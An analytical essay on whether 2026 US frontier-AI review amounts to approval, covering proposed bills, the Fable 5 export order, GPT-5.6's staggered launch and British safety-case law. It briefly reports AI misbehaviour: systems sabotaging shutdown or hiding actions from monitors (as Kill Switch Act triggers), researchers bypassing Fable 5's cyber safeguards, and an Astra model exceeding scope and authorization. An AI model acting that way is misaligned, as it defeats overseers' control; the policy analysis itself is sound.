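The proposal would be tougher if a government agency could do the evaluator's work, as Anthropic would eventually like. The agency's own finding could then count as a violation, and if it could also impose restrictions directly, it would hold a veto. Khan apparently has something like this in mind when she describes Anthropic's position as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government can block or reverse deployments. Even so, a model would reach the public if the agency did nothing.

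### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose. Members of Congress have also drafted texts, starting with the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft leaves the release decision with the developer, who must publish a framework explaining how it determines "whether to deploy such model". Breaches of the transparency duties would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

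The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce those duties, which may matter more than the fines. Like California's SB 53, the draft requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If M's developer had promised in its framework not to release a model as dangerous as M, a court could probably order it to keep that promise.

Under the draft, information that a company gives CAISI also could not "be used by any Federal, State, local, or Tribal government to regulate" the activity it concerns. It is debatable whether this covers CAISI's own test results. If it does, the officials who know most about M could not use what they know to restrict it.

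The draft also provides for licensed outside auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but complains that it doesn't make clear what happens if an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate. A developer might have to hire an auditor and open its records without having to act on the auditor's recommendations.

The sponsors' next version partly addresses that complaint. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in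 one incident of a listed kind, such as helping someone make a weapon. It defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". Because an order could suspend development, the power appears to cover models before release.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would bear the burden of proof. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. To continue beyond that, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would expire after 90 days unless renewed on a fresh finding. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

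This is a veto but not an approval requirement, since a developer that hears nothing may go ahead. Under the bill, large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of any model, and no official has to accept it. The bill has no clause warning the public that being on the resulting register is not approval, and the June draft's transparency and audit sections have no equivalent either. Neither text gives developers a safe harbour for complying.

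A large gap remains below the emergency threshold. If a licensed outside assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. If it finds only that the developer's precautions are inadequate, the developer must describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the assessor gives an opinion on that response. A developer could apparently file an unsatisfactory answer, receive a critical opinion and release the model anyway. An ambitious regulator might try to close the gap by writing a release standard into the minimum requirements for frameworks, but Bullock, discussing the June draft, notes that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

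The FRONTIER Act would also limit federal and state powers. According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. They might still be able to use other laws to restrict a model for other reasons, such as foreign access or a lesser danger. States, including California, could not introduce certification or "other approval" as a condition of release where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk, even though the bill would not create a federal approval requirement.

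### Two bills with different triggers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate, perhaps starting with the removal of a single capability. Violating an emergency order would bring fines of up to $20 million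 a day.

The bill's sponsors were responding to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved experimental models under test. The bill covers companies that already offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. On that description, it might not cover models still in internal testing, like those in the break-in.

An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This requirement would amount to approval only if a bad result barred the developer from selling the model.

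The table applies the 2026 proposals to Model M, assuming that each is fully in force and that the dangerous capability is discovered on 20 March.

| | What could officials do before the release on 1 April? | What if they do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recommend changes; the developer must publish the finding and its response | M goes on sale once CAISI finishes or the deadline passes |
| Anthropic | Perhaps nothing, unless an uncorrected violation over an earlier model bars new releases | M goes on sale |
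| Great American AI Act draft | Seek an injunction if the release would break the developer's own framework | M goes on sale |
| FRONTIER Act | Seek the same injunction, or suspend M if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | M goes on sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nothing until a covered incident occurs | M goes on sale |

### The argument over a veto

Khan accepts that disclosure before release and liability afterwards may be enough for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because damages do not undo an attack and a published warning does not prevent the release. This argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and those acting in concert with it, but not everyone else who had already downloaded the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model later,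 so the need to act in advance is weaker, though a user might already have obtained dangerous information. The argument therefore supports a power to stop a few models quickly more than a rule that holds back every model until officials approve it.

Opponents of a veto can reply that the government isn't equipped to use one. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan thinks the scarcest resource would be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. There is also no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, including loss of control over a model. An overloaded agency with the power to approve releases would hold back useful models, including safer versions of models already on sale. But weak tests make the developer's decision unreliable too, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers,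 so the number of evaluations should be manageable at first. She suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline. That looks like a sensible compromise, since the public would not get an untested model just because CAISI was busy, and the developer would not wait indefinitely.

The fear of political abuse is more serious. A company that needs permission for each new model has good reason not to offend whoever grants it, and officials could exploit that without refusing permission. Khan calls it a legitimate liberal value to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and release. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, as saying that the bill's shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop emergencies.

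Yet officials already have ways to stop a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes this as de facto licensing without due process, under powers not designed for frontier AI. A narrow statutory veto that required written reasons, set time limits and allowed appeals could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

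The FRONTIER Act only partly delivers this. A political appointee would hold the veto, and would have to consult the department's new AI security official but could ignore the advice. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A secretary could therefore delay a rival's launch for 45 days, let the order lapse, and perhaps never have to defend it before a judge. The bill forbids a second provisional order without materially different facts, but 45 days is a long time in this industry. Early court review of provisional orders would clearly improve the bill.

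Industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a problem with or without a veto. CAISI would need to hire people from the leading developers and, under OpenAI's blueprint, work with those developers on its methods. If established companies shaped the tests and officials could block the release of any model that failed, those companies could keep out new competitors. Without a veto, captured tests would do less damage to competition but would still mislead the public. Khan argues that an authoritative institution that relied on industry's standards would give industry's preferences the credibility of government judgement. She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over their content.

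Her argument leads to the main objection to review without a veto, that the developer gains official credibility while the public gains no control. The best answer is that an honest evaluation can also destroy credibility. If CAISI published its finding about M, customers, insurers and journalists could all act on it, and the developer could hardly present the evaluation as an endorsement. But this works only if CAISI finishes the evaluation and publishes it. A developer that releases a model after a missed deadline could still say it had submitted the model to the government.

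A veto would not remove the risk of false comfort either. Thierer warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the official standard and do no more. Under the FRONTIER Act, M's developer could tell customers that the commerce secretary had the power to suspend M and had not used it. That would be true even if nobody at the department had looked at M, and it would sound more reassuring than a similar statement about an agency without that power.

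## Did the US government approve GPT-5.6?

Legally, the US government did not approve GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not need permission to release the model to the public on 9 July 2026, and a White House official denied that the government had given any. But for the previous two weeks OpenAI had limited the model to a few customers because officials asked it to, and it lifted the limit only after the government had run more tests. Several news outlets called the outcome an approval, which was legally wrong but closer to the truth in practice, because a month earlier the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models off the market.

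### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump set up the federal review of frontier models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it with about three hours' notice, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. A leaked draft of the order already contained a clause written to address that worry.

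*Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, keeps the clause as section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Section 3(b) instead directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

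In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Many press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order does not specify what happens if officials are still testing after 30 days.

Section 3(c) stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for licensing, but it does not ban licensing outright. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and it gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. An agency with a suitable statute could therefore still stop a model, and the developer could not sue it for breaching section 3(c).

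### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order came after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, alerted the administration that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the researchers got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were meant to prevent.

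Lutnick apparently intended the models to go offline. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising this would have to happen, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal. Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. It believed it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient, so it made more. The official said that agency heads gradually approved them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Atlantic Council reports that, in the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

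"Approved" is a fair word for what happened to Fable 5, because an order was in force and Anthropic had to satisfy officials before they would lift it. But the model was already on sale, so the episode was closer to a product recall than to approval before release.

The reasons for the order are disputed. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Some officials gave a different kind of reason, complaining in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. They may have meant only that the company was slow to address the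 flaw. But if they meant that it had not cooperated enough with a voluntary scheme, other developers had good reason to doubt that the scheme was voluntary.

### Two weeks of waiting for GPT-5.6

When OpenAI's next model was almost ready, two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

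On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for about 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, but said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned open access, in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

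OpenAI's own rules do not seem to have required the delay. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, stayed below the company's highest level of cyber risk in its tests. But OpenAI argued that uncertainty about the model justified a phased release, and it planned two more weeks of testing by human experts. It might have phased the release even without the request, though Altman's remark about open access suggests otherwise.

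CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". Late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official then disputed that the government had given any green light, approval or clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

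OpenAI seems to have been less careful. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the news of a green light to the company. Altman also said on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. He did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had asked for minor adjustments or for changes without which they would have objected to the launch.

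### How the press described the launch

Other outlets' versions of the Axios report differed on who had given the approval. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (Nair, 2026) named the Commerce Department and said Reuters could not verify the story. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, named the White House. An AFP report in Geo News, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), referred to the US government in general, and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI rolls out latest version of ChatGPT to public* (2026) referred to the Trump administration. The headlines of Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* and The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) stated the permission as fact. Axios' own launch-day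 report, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), mentioned only a request.

| Report | Wording | What the wording implies | Does it fit GPT-5.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair, for Reuters | Commerce "has approved" a broad launch | An agency made a decision | The White House denied it |
| Holmberg, for DW | The White House "has now cleared the launch" | Officials checked the model and let it through | Officials did test it; they denied clearing it |
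| Geo News, from AFP | The government "reportedly approved a broader launch" | Officials made a decision, if the report is right | The White House denied it |
| Engadget | OpenAI "had to submit" the models "for approval" | The law required a submission | No |
| Washington Examiner | The administration "reportedly lifted its restrictions" | A binding restriction had been in force | No, though it fits Fable 5 |
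| Stan, for The Next Web | "Cleared for release through a government access process" | The release depended on passing an official process | Not in law; arguably in practice |
| Axios, on launch day | OpenAI staggered the rollout "per a U.S. government request" | The company agreed to wait | Yes |

Most of the seven judgements in the table go back to the same Axios story, so they are not independent. The table mainly shows how a phrase from one anonymous source turned into firmer legal language. "Green light" could mean that officials had granted permission, or only that they had told OpenAI they had no more questions. Reuters and AFP attributed the claim to Axios, whereas The Next Web put "approval" in its headline on 9 July, apparently after Axios had added the White House denial to its story.

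The Fable 5 case probably added to the confusion. DW, AFP and Engadget all covered the two stories together, so a reader could easily conclude that Commerce had restricted both companies in the same way, when in fact Anthropic had received a legal order and OpenAI a request. But a journalist who wrote only that OpenAI had chosen to release its model would have left out the most newsworthy fact, that the company had waited for the government.

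### The August framework and Astra

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. But they were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so they are working largely from memory.

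The known details of the framework come from people at the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. One source said in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were building a frontier model. Various officials, rather than a single agency, review each model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting this late makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a problem and makes any delay more expensive.

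The framework excludes open models, those with published weights. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before release, since a developer cannot withdraw an open model afterwards. The exclusion also makes "licensing" a poor description of the American market as a whole, because a company could release a powerful open model without entering the process.

OpenAI's Astra went through government review soon afterwards. Semafor reported in late July that Altman would brief Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the company's latest advanced model, which was probably Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Altman confirmed in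 Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September.

By OpenAI's own measure, Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet there are no reports of a similar public dispute over its release. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly because the company now understood the process. OpenAI may also have learned which safeguards officials expected and added them before anyone asked. In that case the government's influence would have grown while becoming harder for outsiders to see.

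OpenAI also still withholds models on its own judgement. At the end of September it dropped the release of a newer Astra model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

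### The five legal questions

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 look alike in the news reports but give different answers to the questions that separate review from approval.

| | Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Is release unlawful until the reviewer acts? | Yes for foreign nationals, if the order was valid | No |
| Can the reviewer forbid it? | Yes, on the same condition | Not under Executive Order 14409; Commerce might have tried another export order |
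| What does silence mean? | The ban continues | Nothing in law; in practice OpenAI might have kept waiting |
| Is there a formal decision on release for a court to review? | Yes, the Commerce letter, though court review is limited | No; officials deny having made one |
| Does the outcome change who is liable? | Not by itself | Not by itself; the order contains no safe harbour |

By these tests, GPT-5.6 and Astra both went through a review without a veto. The White House official was right that the law required no permission. The statement that decisions rest "entirely" with the companies is harder to accept, because OpenAI had said publicly that it limited the launch at the government's request and would have preferred a different one.

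### Did officials gain a veto anyway?

A government has a veto in practice if developers expect it to stop a release it dislikes, regardless of the law on pre-release review. Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI agreed to wait, and an OpenAI executive deciding whether to refuse the White House would surely have thought about that.

The Fable 5 order probably gave the government more leverage, but it may not have been the only reason, or even the main one, why OpenAI waited. Axios was told that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown, and no report describes a threat against OpenAI. The company also wanted to help shape the framework, which gave it a reason to cooperate even if it had nothing to fear.

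The strength of this veto also depends on whether Commerce could lawfully do this again. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

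A more basic question is whether using Fable 5 involves an export at all. Under the export rules, giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But this applies only if the company releases the technology, and Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The department has ruled that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

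Commerce's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities that way, access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the rule on exports to foreigners inside the country expressly excludes object code. The comparison seems persuasive under the current rules, though Commerce could try to rewrite them.

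Even a valid order of this kind would not be a full veto, because a developer that could verify its customers' citizenship could keep serving Americans. Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone because Anthropic had no such check, but a developer might have one next time. It would still lose its foreign customers, which few frontier developers could afford for long.

The courts may not settle the matter soon. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, so a judge may find nothing left to rule on. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the rules, also exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that the department broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Officials may therefore be able to keep threatening controls whose legality no court has tested.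 The threat would be effective even if the controls were unlawful, because developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, and a developer could win its lawsuit only after that.

### Can a developer challenge a request?

Suppose an official phones the developer of Model M on 20 March and asks it to postpone the release planned for 1 April, and the developer agrees. A court would probably find no final agency action to review. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The official's request leaves the developer legally free to release M the next day. OpenAI would have had the same problem if it had wanted to challenge the request about GPT-5.6.

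Suppose instead the official adds that Commerce will otherwise send a letter like the one Anthropic received. The developer might then have a constitutional claim like the one in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality, which had no power to ban books, wrote to distributors listing titles it considered objectionable for young readers and reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, but the Supreme Court found a system of informal censorship. It did not accept that the distributor had acted voluntarily, since people do not lightly ignore an official's veiled threat to prosecute them.

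The Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to go easier on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them to punish or suppress speech. They found that the allegations, if true, described coercion. Factors in identifying coercion include the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

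On these criteria, a claim over GPT-5.6 would be arguable but weak. Lutnick had power over OpenAI and had just used it against a competitor, and Altman publicly called the result bad news. But the known facts include no threat, and OpenAI called its own conduct voluntary, which a government lawyer would certainly quote.

Another obstacle is that both cases protect speech under the First Amendment. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calling AI an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology." The government would reply that it was worried about what the model could do to computer networks, not about any opinion it might express. That reply looks strong for hacking tools but would look much weaker if officials asked a developer to change a model's political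 answers before release.

Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have an even harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue because they had not adequately linked the platforms' decisions about their posts to pressure from officials. OpenAI could provide evidence linking the delay to government pressure, but a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next model has little reason to do so. Courts may therefore never review informal pressure, even if it is unconstitutional.

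### Cooperation, licensing or discretion?

On the most favourable reading, OpenAI cooperated freely, though the government's recent action against Anthropic had made refusing riskier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accurately describes the order's text as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of formal licensing. But the research service also suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect other companies' compliance.

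Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks that the export controls, the limited launch and the secret framework together do. On this view, the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The evidence fits this view for the closed models of two companies in the summer of 2026. It does not cover open models, and many companies with less advanced systems are likely to stay outside the framework. Conner also overstates the significance of the "green light" report by treating it as "formalizing" government approval, since the report was anonymous and the White House contradicted it.

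Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who discloses that he is going to work for OpenAI, agrees that the scheme is really compulsory preapproval. His main complaint, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, is that nobody knows the requirements, including the administration. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request until they had a safety standard. That was wrong, since GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after its preview, before the framework was finished. But his complaint holds up, because OpenAI made unspecified changes in response to unpublished concerns, and Google or Meta could not learn from the episode what they would have to do.

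Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, focuses on the same problem but does not treat review itself as illegitimate. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion". A governance process has published thresholds, time limits, outcomes that outsiders can understand and someone accountable for them, whereas discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy argues that keeping the tests secret does not justify keeping the rules secret, because the government has long published export control criteria, such as the encryption key lengths covered, while keeping its assessment methods classified. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had similarly warned in June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

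The discretion reading explains the episode best. Under a licensing law, OpenAI would have had conditions to meet and could have appealed a refusal. Even China's filing system, which also delays products, ends with a number on a published list. OpenAI had no set conditions, right of appeal or published listing, and the government could influence the launch while denying that it had decided anything. The extent of that influence is uncertain because OpenAI never tested it by refusing. There is even less evidence about Astra, since little is known beyond the fact that officials reviewed the model and OpenAI released it.

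This arrangement benefits both companies and officials. De Mooy notes that companies could advertise that their models had "successfully completed the 30-day security review", while officials can say, as they did in July, that they gave no permission. CAISI might have checked both claims, but the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. If an attacker used GPT-5.6 to shut down a hospital network, the public would not know whether OpenAI had ignored a warning, officials had missed the danger, or officials had seen it and decided not to object.

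## Does a regulator that accepts a safety case share responsibility for it?

A British regulator that accepts an offshore safety case is responsible for its decision to let the platform operate, but the operator remains responsible for the platform's safety. This division is clear in the regulations but harder to maintain in practice, because regulators comment on the argument before they accept it, and because after a disaster people ask what everyone who signed the document had checked. Frontier AI developers have adopted safety cases without a regulator to accept them, so the same company usually writes the argument, judges it and accepts the remaining risk.

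### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. They describe this as part of a move from detailed rules to goals. The regulator decides what a company must achieve, and the company, which knows its own plant best, works out how to achieve it and shows that it has.

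The offshore oil industry adopted the idea much later. On 6 July 1988, condensate (a light, flammable liquid) leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. A maintenance crew had taken a safety valve off a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, also examined the government's role. An inspector had visited the month before without finding the failings the inquiry uncovered, and Cullen thought such visits were too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

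Cullen's central recommendation, in 1990, was that each operator should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. This was a less obvious remedy than hiring more inspectors. The government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, whose new offshore division started work in April 1991. Barrell (1992), who ran the division, listed the preparation and acceptance of safety cases among its top priorities. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994) reported that HSE and the industry then agreed on 61 priority cases, or "exemplars", so that operators could learn from the first assessments.

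Requiring the operator to write the safety argument shifts blame toward the operator if the argument is wrong. If a regulator prescribes the thickness of a fire wall and the wall fails, the operator can say it followed the rules. But if the operator chose the thickness and argued that it was enough, the regulator has to answer only for accepting that argument.

### What acceptance means offshore

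The current rules for the open sea are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. An operator must normally submit its safety case at least six months before it plans to start producing oil, and it may not start until the authority has accepted the case. For oil and gas, the authority is HSE acting jointly with the energy secretary, whose officials run the regime with HSE as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

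HSE and the operator talk a good deal during those six months. Oil & Gas Journal's *NEW SAFETY RULES CHALLENGE U.K. OPERATORS, REGULATORS*, an HSE official's account of the first offshore regime, describes an initial screening, a detailed assessment by specialists, and written "issue notes" about anything that might prevent acceptance. So the case HSE accepts may contain answers to HSE's own questions. A late decision delays the platform. The regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2022) tells staff to get the operator's agreement to an extension, but an operator that refuses still has no accepted case.

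The regulator's role continues after it accepts a safety case. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and a revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also direct the operator to revise the case, giving reasons, and if the revision is not good enough, it can suspend the case, which means the platform must stop operating.

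Acceptance is clearly an approval by the tests that separate review from approval, but it is much less clear what the regulator has found. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for inspectors on the previous version of the rules, states that acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors decide whether the document contains a reasoned case for health and safety. They should reject it if, for example, the method of assessing risks is too weak to support the operator's decisions, or the operator could reasonably do more to reduce them. But HSE reads "demonstrate" as "show", not "prove", and the guide states that "no verification is involved" when inspectors accept a case on the information in it and the operator's clarifications.

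HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious offence because it would have accepted the case on a false basis. HSE also inspects platforms, and the operator must appoint independent specialists to examine the parts that prevent or limit a major accident. According to the guide, the regulations place no duties on these specialists. The operator must run an effective examination scheme, so it cannot pass the blame to a specialist who misses a crack.

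In a passage on exemptions, the same guide describes accepting a safety case as "giving permission", which suggests that HSE does more than read it. HSE can fairly deny responsibility for a faulty valve that the operator described as sound, but it could not so easily deny responsibility for a case that left out fire altogether, because noticing the omission was its job. The word "acceptance" does not seem to have stopped people, even inside HSE, from confusing permission with safety. The HSE official writing in Oil & Gas Journal called an accepted case "approved".

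For a smaller decision, such as drilling a well, the operator only has to notify the authority, normally 21 days ahead, and may begin unless the authority objects. The American drug law of 1938 had the same structure. The same British regulations also require full approval for larger decisions, so the government evidently saw no need to choose one legal form for a whole industry.

### Examination without acceptance onshore

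Buhl and colleagues say that operators of onshore and offshore petrochemical sites need a regulator to approve their safety case before they can get a licence. This is roughly right for offshore sites, although the regulations refer to acceptance rather than a licence, but it does not match the regulations for onshore sites.

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) cover chemical plants, fuel depots and similar sites in Britain. Operators of the most hazardous sites must produce a safety report, which does much the same job as a safety case. Under regulation 22, the regulator must, within a reasonable time of receiving the report, either communicate "the conclusions of its examination" to the operator or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating. The regulation does not mention acceptance or approval.

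Under regulation 9, *Purposes of safety reports*, the operator of a new site may not start building or operating, or make certain changes to its stock of dangerous substances, until it has received the authority's conclusions. But the conclusions need not be favourable. If officials reply that the report is thin on emergency planning, the operator can begin, though HSE can still use its ordinary enforcement powers to demand improvements.

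The authority must prohibit operation only when the measures for preventing and limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient", and it may do so when an operator has not submitted a required document on time. A chemical plant may therefore open with a mediocre report, although an equally mediocre argument can keep an oil platform closed.

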